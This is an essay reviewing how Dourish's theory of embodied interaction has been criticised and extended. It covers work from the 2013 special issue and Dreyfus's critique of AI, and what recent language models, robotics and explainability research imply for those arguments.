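Several readers noticed that Dourish's book on embodied interaction contains very little about bodies. Others were already filling this gap, including Klemmer, Hartmann and Takayama (2006), who drew five themes for designers from theories of embodiment in *How Bodies Matter*: thinking through doing, performance, visibility, risk and thick practice. Risk, the least obvious of these, gives people a reason to pay attention. A woodcarver has this reason because a cut cannot be undone, but someone with an undo button lacks it.

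The fullest response came in March 2013, when *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction* published a special issue on embodied interaction. It grew out of a workshop where 40 people discussed what had become of the idea in the decade since the book. Dag Svanæs went back to Merleau-Ponty, whom Dourish had used sparingly. In one of Merleau-Ponty's examples, a blind man stops feeling his stick as an object in his hand because he feels the ground at its tip. Svanæs used this idea that tools can extend the body to explain how people perceive through digital technology. He also argued that designers should use their own bodies to explore how a product feels while they are still inventing it.

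David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist, studied a choreographer and dancers. Dancers often rehearse by "marking", or sketching a phrase with small, incomplete movements. In an experiment, Kirsh found that they learned a phrase better by marking it than by dancing it in full or imagining it. This finding gives the body a more specific role than it has in Dourish's book. The claim that meaning arises through shared practice gives no reason to expect a partial movement to teach more than a complete one.

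Kirsh's article also shows that the word "embodied", which Dourish used against cognitivism, had spread to people trying to reform it. Some theories of embodied cognition keep representations but make them less abstract and less confined to the brain, as Marshall, Antle and colleagues (2013) note in their *Introduction to the Special Issue*. The editors were also unsure whether embodied interaction was a single concept, and cited a count of at least twelve meanings of "embodiment" in cognitive science.

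Dourish accepts the criticism in his epilogue and calls the absence of bodies "somewhat strategic, if problematic". He wanted to lead readers back to ethnomethodology, and he wonders whether more attention to bodies would have caused problems of its own. He also admits that the book was blind to important issues. Toni Robertson, who had been using Merleau-Ponty to study cooperative work, tried to make him see them while he was still writing.

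The strategy explains the book's emphasis, but it doesn't excuse the omission, because people's bodies affect how they can take part in shared activities. In another article in the special issue, Francis Quek and Francisco Oliveira describe a glove they built that let blind and severely visually impaired students feel where their teacher was pointing on a diagram. Without it, those students miss what the teacher means by "this" and "here." Participation is central to Dourish's theory, so the theory needs to account for people who cannot see the gesture.

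The special issue also partly supports Dourish. Paul Luff and colleagues analysed conversations between people in different places who used the T-Room, a prototype meant to help each side see what the other was referring to. They concluded that studying the body is not enough, because the environment around it matters just as much. Dourish had been trying to make a similar point, but his term "embodiment" directed readers to the body.

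### "Embodied" as a product category

Dourish found another reading more frustrating, that embodied interaction is simply tangible computing. He replies that desktop computing is embodied too. He blames the misreading on a "taxonomic mindset", which treats "embodied" as a label for sorting interfaces, and on his own decisions to begin from tangible computing and to build the book around the phrase "embodied interaction". He regrets not tying the argument to ubiquitous computing, the larger programme that included the tangible work.

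By 2013 the same confusion had reached gesture control. Companies were selling systems that tracked people's movements as "natural user interfaces". Kenton O'Hara and colleagues objected in the special issue that calling them natural treats the body as an object whose movements have ready-made meanings. People make a gesture meaningful through their dealings with each other and with the things around them. A raised hand can be a greeting, a bid at an auction or a request to speak, and a sensor that detects only the hand cannot distinguish between these.

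### The weakest chapter

Dourish agrees with Gromala about the design principles. When the book came out, he thought the design chapter was its weakest, and he still thought so twelve years later. But he found it useful in teaching and in talking to designers, and he suggests that its abstraction helped it last. Mobile phones were not yet especially important when he was writing, and specific advice about the devices of 2001 would soon have looked dated. Marshall and colleagues agreed, comparing the chapter to a wine that was challenging when young.

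Durability alone is a weak defence of Dourish's principles, since advice too general to be wrong also lasts. The principles on meaning and coupling are specific enough to rule out locked labels and hidden synchronisation failures, and a designer could reasonably disagree with them. It is harder to think of a design that "computation is a medium" would rule out.

Dourish also lists what he would add. The political theorist Jane Bennett and the sociologist Bruno Latour could have helped him connect his close-up view of people using things to larger questions about agency and politics. Above all he names Peter-Paul Verbeek, a philosopher who studies how technologies mediate between people and the world. In Verbeek's best-known example, an ultrasound scan in pregnancy presents the fetus as a possible patient and gives the parents decisions they would not otherwise have faced. Verbeek's account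 of how technologies affect their users would temper Dourish's third principle, that users make the meaning of technologies, because parents who bring their own meanings to the scan still face the choices it creates.

In *Talking about interaction*, Reeves and Beck describe a dispute over the word "interaction" that began around 2015. Verbeek suggested that "mediation" might serve designers better, and Alex Taylor, an HCI researcher, argued that talk of interaction kept attention on the interface and away from society at large. Kasper Hornbæk and Antti Oulasvirta replied in 2017 that the field needed better definitions of interaction, not a replacement for it. Reeves and Beck defend the loose usage, arguing that it holds HCI's many research communities together. Part of Taylor's complaint applies to Dourish, who had already conceded in his book's epilogue that his view of interaction was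 "relatively microsocial".

### The idea in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 SIGCHI, the professional body for HCI researchers, gave Dourish its Lifetime Research Award. According to UC Irvine's *Paul Dourish Receives SIGCHI Lifetime Research Award* (2025), the prize goes to the most fundamental and influential research in the field. His award covers more than three decades of work, including the book.

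Researchers are still revising the idea. *Interaction-Centered Intelligence* (2026) extends it to people and AI systems creating things together. In *Environmental Interaction* (2026), schraefel, Ng and colleagues in Southampton and Bath applied it in older people's homes. They had found that older adults wanted to stay strong but struggled to keep up exercise programmes, so they looked for exercise in everyday movements. Standing up from a chair is also a box squat, and pulling a door open is also a row. The team put sensors into ordinary domestic settings to detect such movements and point out that they were also exercises, so that people could repeat a movement, vary it or just notice it.

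In four trial deployments, participants were surprised and delighted, and responded with "I can do that!" These reactions show that people welcomed the new description of their movements, but not that anyone became stronger.

The team say they build on embodied interaction but move the site of interaction from the designed object to the action itself. They group embodied interaction with tangible interfaces, as an approach centred on deliberate engagement with physical artefacts. Dourish would reject part of that description, though his definition on page 126 refers to "engaged interaction with artifacts". The chair illustrates his second principle well, since one movement has two meanings at once. It fits the third less well, because the participants had stood up from chairs all their lives without thinking of it as a squat until the designers told them it was one.

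## What does the argument imply about artificial intelligence?

Dourish has written very little about AI. In the 1999 draft, he cites Philip Agre's *Computation and Human Experience* (1997) as an embodied approach to AI's problems and leaves the question of how Agre's ideas relate to his own for "further work".

Agre co-wrote Pengi, the game-playing program that Vera and Simon insisted was symbolic. In the game, a player and some penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. Pengi tracked the roles that objects played, whereas a planner like Shakey's would give every block a name and a position and update the list whenever something moved. Agre called these roles "deictic representations", after words like "this" and "here", whose reference depends on the speaker's situation. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, quotes Agre's explanation that different objects can fill a role at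 different times and that the program treats them all the same way. Agre drew a rough analogy with Heidegger's ready-to-hand. In the game, a block is something to kick, much as Dourish's mouse is a means of pointing. But Agre was trying to build a machine that worked this way, while Dourish was describing people who use machines.

In *Ask the Experts*, Dourish says he teaches students that they cannot rely on AI-generated text being correct. He had one class generate essays with ChatGPT and check the facts. Almost all the essays contained major errors, and the students caught only some of them. The errors were plausible, and ChatGPT did not show its sources as a web page might. When Dourish used ChatGPT himself, it kept repeating mistakes he had corrected. He worries that graduates will keep using these systems but lose the inclination to check them. Later models make fewer such errors, but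 his worry still applies because people have less reason to check a source that is usually right.

### Three claims

None of this amounts to a theory of language models. To find out what the embodied critique implies about them, it helps to separate three claims:

- **Participation:** people's understanding arises from taking part in a shared world.
- **Performance:** a system that does not take part in that world cannot perform intelligently.
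- **Use:** people settle what an AI system's output means by using it.

Dourish argues for the claim about participation, and his argument that people make the meaning of technology in general covers the claim about use. The claim about performance is closer to Dreyfus's views, and it doesn't follow from the claim about participation. For example, people learn their way around a city by walking in it, but a navigation app gives good directions without doing so. Deriving the claim about performance requires a further premise, that only participation can produce the abilities people gain from it. Dourish never defends this premise, and his advice to designers doesn't require it, though Dreyfus did defend something like it.

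### Why Dreyfus thought Heideggerian AI had failed

Marvin Minsky, who headed MIT's AI laboratory, thought that a program with a few million facts about everyday objects would have common sense. Dreyfus replied that the hard part was knowing which facts mattered in a given situation. One version of this difficulty is the frame problem. When something changes, a program with a stored model of the world has to work out which of its other facts might have changed too. Minsky proposed giving the program descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, that listed the facts normally relevant there. But the program would first need another description to recognise that it was at a birthday party, and so on, which is the same regress Dreyfus had found in rules.

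By 2007 several researchers had tried to build AI along more Heideggerian lines. Rodney Brooks of MIT made robots that kept checking their sensors and had no internal model to get out of date. Dreyfus considered this an important advance, but he objected that the robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings, as ants do. He had a similar complaint about Agre's program Pengi. When a block of ice came close, the program followed a rule and learned nothing from the result. Brooks and Agre had avoided the frame problem by building systems for which nothing new could become relevant.

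Dreyfus saw more promise in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's work on smell in rabbits. Freeman found that when a rabbit learns a new smell, the patterns of brain activity for all the other smells shift. On his account, past experience has changed a hungry rabbit's brain so that it responds to a carrot's smell directly, as something to eat, without looking up a stored fact about carrots. Dreyfus thought this could explain why animals don't face the frame problem.

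A carrot matters to a rabbit only because rabbits get hungry. Dreyfus concluded that a program able to learn to act intelligently in the human world would need "a model of a body very much like ours", with our needs, pleasures, pains, ways of moving and cultural background. He did not think anyone would ever build one. His conclusion is a specific form of the missing premise, since it implies that the right things will not stand out to a program without a body and needs like ours.

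### How a language model differs from a rule book

In the systems Dreyfus first attacked, programmers had to write down what the machine knew. Someone had to enter the fact that guests bring presents to a birthday party, and then the exceptions. The developers of a language model do something else:

1. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers.
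2. The model, a network with billions of adjustable numbers, takes the tokens so far and calculates a probability for every possible next token.
3. During training, the software compares this prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the network slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over an enormous amount of writing.
4. Developers then train the model further, for instance on people's ratings of its answers and on problems whose solutions a program can check.
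5. In use, the model selects a probable token, adds it to the text and calculates again.

Nobody gives the network a list of what is relevant at a birthday party. The effect of each word depends on the words around it, so the network links "check" to chess in one text and to a restaurant bill in another. Dreyfus's regress doesn't arise here, because it starts with a rule that somebody has to judge suitable for the occasion, and the network performs the same kind of arithmetic whatever the subject.

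Training a language model resembles the way Freeman's rabbit learns in one respect. The model uses the same numbers for every subject, so an adjustment made for one text can affect how it handles many others. Freeman contrasted this kind of memory with that of computers, which store each item in its own compartment. That difference no longer distinguishes brains from machines, although the rabbit learns by satisfying its hunger and a language model has no hunger.

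Dreyfus's example of betting on a horse shows what has changed. A bettor usually considers the horse's age, record and jockey. Occasionally the decisive fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner, and people can recognize that such a fact matters when they come across it. A language model can also identify the allergy as relevant if the prompt mentions it, because people have written a lot about allergies, breathing and racing. It will not detect goldenrod beside the track unless someone mentions it in the prompt or connects the model to a camera.

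### Learning from the traces of other people's participation

Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, reply to Dreyfus directly. They concede that models "seem to know which facts are relevant" in many situations, and they expect further improvement, but they deny that this shows understanding. In their view, sceptics and enthusiasts both wrongly assumed that only something that understands can produce meaningful text.

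Durt and colleagues' alternative starts from the later Wittgenstein's view of meaning as use. As people talk and write, they create recurring phrases, sequences and associations, which then guide what others say. Some of the meaning is therefore in these patterns, which a model can learn from text. Durt and colleagues compare language to a glove that speakers' hands have shaped and that shapes their movements in turn; in this comparison, a language model moves the glove with no hand inside.

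Durt and colleagues tested GPT-3 with a question from a survey about people's experiences of the Covid pandemic. GPT-3 answered that it had felt more anxious and had intrusive thoughts about the virus, unlike anything it had experienced before. The answer would pass for a typical response, although GPT-3 had not lived through a pandemic. Durt and colleagues add that even a vast collection of text captures only part of how people use language, and that readers fill in much of the missing context.

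Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, reach a compatible conclusion using the example of chess. They first point out that Dreyfus, contrary to a popular charge, never said that computers would never play good chess. In 1965 he accepted that a computer can in principle solve any problem with explicit data and rules, but he classed chess as "uncomputable" in practice. A program could not examine all of the possible games, of which there are at least 10<sup>120</sup>, and there was no mathematical shortcut like the one that solves nim, a game played with matchsticks. The remaining option was to narrow the search with experts' rules of thumb, but Dreyfus thought experts could not put what they knew into rules.

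Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, supplemented its search with a database of 700,000 grandmaster games. When a position matched one in the database, Deep Blue looked up what the grandmasters had played and how the games had ended, and favoured moves with a good record. Martin and Williams argue that a machine can draw on records of skilled behaviour in this way without anyone having to turn the skill into rules, and they call this the "neglected alternative" in Dreyfus's argument. They see language models as a later use of the same idea.

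Chess programs no longer need the records either. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned to play better than any human by playing against itself. A system does not need even second-hand participation where explicit rules define success.

### What later results refute

The strongest version of the performance claim is that no system without a human-like body and needs can do demanding intellectual work. As Google DeepMind reported in July 2025, a version of its Gemini model solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit, and the official graders gave it a gold-medal score. Later models have solved open research problems. The strongest version of the claim is therefore false, because none of these systems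 has a body.

Such proofs are also hard to explain on the account that Durt and colleagues gave of GPT-3 and its early successors. They liken a model's output to a collage of existing phrases and patterns, which describes the pandemic answer well. They allow that a collage can be new, but they do not explain why its pieces should form a correct derivation. Training on problems with checkable answers may be part of the explanation, since it rewards answers for being correct rather than typical.

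The contest problems were well defined, which means mathematicians had already decided what to ask. Winograd and Flores had pointed out that somebody has to interpret a situation before a program can reason about it, and a mathematics contest does not test whether a model can make that interpretation.

A narrower version of the claim concerns physical skill, where a body should matter most. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) took models trained on text and images from the web and trained them further on recordings of a robot arm, so that they produced movements in the same way as words. Asked which object in view might help to hammer a nail, the system chose a rock. It succeeded in about 62% of trials with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, roughly twice the rate of an earlier system. Dreyfus's condition was a detailed model of a human body and its motivations, which RT-2 lacked.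 The claim that such a system cannot control a body at all is no longer plausible. The failed trials allow a more modest claim, that such models are unreliable at physical tasks, but this describes the technology of 2023 and gives no reason to expect a permanent limit.

Language models still depend on people who take part in the world, because those people wrote the text the models are trained on. But keeping a role for "participation" in this way means giving up most of Dreyfus's conclusion, since he held that the machine itself would need something like our body and upbringing.

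No test of performance could settle one version of the argument. In *What Can Computers Do Now?* (2024), Schuering and Schmid argued that AI had not completely disproved Dreyfus, partly because systems displayed abilities such as ethical reasoning in "an almost imposter-type way". If even a flawless display would count as imposture, the claim is about understanding rather than performance.

Winograd has moved in the same direction. In *What's up with AI*, a talk at the Topos Institute, Winograd (2025) listed ten candidates for the difference between humans and computers, including consciousness, understanding and meaning, and then added "Care". The term comes from Heidegger, and Winograd quotes Rousse and Spivak's account of it, in which people are already involved with things that matter to them before they reflect on their values. Raising a child, for example, is not a problem with an optimal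 solution.

Dreyfus had also said that nothing matters to a computer, but he inferred that computers would fail at certain tasks. Winograd's contrast does not imply any such failure, because a system could do excellent mathematics without caring about it. The new results therefore do not refute Winograd, and his point does not support any limit on what machines can do.

### Who settles what an output means

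These results do not weaken the claim about use, because that claim is not about what machines can do. Suppose a chatbot replies to a list of symptoms with "consider seeing a doctor". One reader takes this as a warning and another as a routine disclaimer, and they act differently. But use does not determine everything about an output. A wrong date in a student's essay is still wrong even if the whole class accepts it, and Dourish's fact-checking exercise would make no sense otherwise.

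Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, apply Dourish to explaining what AI systems do. They imagine a clinic that uses a simple score to decide which patients with chest pain should see a cardiologist the same day. An abnormal heart trace adds one point, raised troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases) adds one, and being over 65 adds half a point. A clear cause unrelated to the heart subtracts one. The threshold is two points. A patient over 65 with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points and waits. When the laboratory reports raised troponin, the score rises to 2.5, and the nurse can tell the physician exactly why the decision changed.

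In the second half of the story, the clinic uses a chatbot. The physician asks what would happen if only the troponin result were different, and the chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture. Pafla and colleagues conclude that a system is explainable when its users can change something, predict the effect and hold the system to that prediction, and that fluent reasons alone are not enough.

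Pafla and colleagues are also sceptical of attempts to explain a model by looking inside it. Anthropic's researchers traced how an older model, Claude 3.5, got from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" when completing a sentence about a state capital. The method gave interpretable results for only about 35% of prompts, and the researchers had to group parts of the network into concepts by hand. Pafla and colleagues warn that people may then mistake their own categories for the model's. The warning is fair, but the researchers also checked their interpretation by altering those parts of the network, a test that could have shown it to be wrong.

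The argument uses invented scenarios, which make the criterion clear but do not show that clinicians make better decisions when a system meets it. The comparison also favours the score, since Pafla and colleagues wrote the chatbot's evasive lines. Real staff could change the troponin result and run the model again, although one rerun would not show how it would assess the next patient. Pafla and colleagues accept that a language model with a visible, editable record of its assumptions might meet their standard. They cite earlier experiments, including one of their own, as evidence that persuasive explanations of wrong answers sometimes lead people to abandon right ones, which supports Dourish's worry about plausible errors.

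Rost (2026), in *Co-Disclosing the Computer*, takes Dourish's ideas in almost the opposite direction. He imagines a computer that has no fixed applications and takes shape as the person uses it. The user opens a blank page and types "To Stephanie". A language model interprets this as the start of an email and writes the code for an address line and a message field, which the computer runs immediately. When the user mentions stopping at the shop, the system offers to insert the couple's shared shopping list.

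Rost's paper is conceptual and his examples are imaginary, so it offers no evidence that people could work this way. It also conflicts with Pafla and colleagues, who draw on the same book to ask for stable controls that people can learn and rely on, while Rost wants the controls to change with the activity. Dourish's account of coupling favours stability, because users cannot easily notice that a connection has failed if they have never seen it working. Rost's example also has the model treat "To Stephanie" as the start of an email before the user has shown what it is. If it is the dedication of a poem, the user has to undo the email before starting to write.

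The broadest proposal is Nicholas Davis's in *Interaction-Centered Intelligence*. Davis built earlier programs that draw together with a person, and he argues that researchers should study the interaction over time as well as the finished drawing, which doesn't show who adapted to whom or where the two got stuck and recovered. That is a sensible way to study collaboration, and his earlier methods for charting it could produce evidence. But he also claims that intelligence itself emerges through interaction and not solely through computation inside a system, which goes well beyond the idea that people settle what an output means. Davis offers a framework for this claim but no new experiment, and the claim doesn't obviously fit a model that solves olympiad problems by itself.

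### Suchman and Winograd on the current systems

In *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, Suchman (2023) objects to discussing AI as a single thing, and asks how people came to assume it is one even while they argue about what it does. In a passage quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, she describes "AI" as a label for currently dominant techniques that extract statistical correlations from large datasets. She thinks the term's "strategic vagueness" serves the people promoting it. Her definition mostly describes how developers make these systems rather than what the systems can do, so it doesn't count against the mathematical results. But her objection is a useful check on how people report those results, because the gold-medal score belongs to a particular model rather than to AI in general.

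She and Winograd discussed the subject in public at Stanford in October 2025. In his own talk later that month, Winograd said that AI was accelerating society's problems rather than causing them, and he was more worried about surveillance and the loss of trust than about a distant catastrophe. He also doubted the usual approach to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, because he said it naively assumes that someone can state general "human values". He preferred to add guardrails step by step against particular kinds of response. Someone must still state what is unacceptable, but a narrow prohibition is easier to agree on and revise than a complete account of what matters.

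Winograd told The Almanac, a local newspaper, "What machines take over depends on what you let them take over." This is true when people deliberately hand over a task. But Dourish worries that people, including his students, can also hand over the checking without deciding to.
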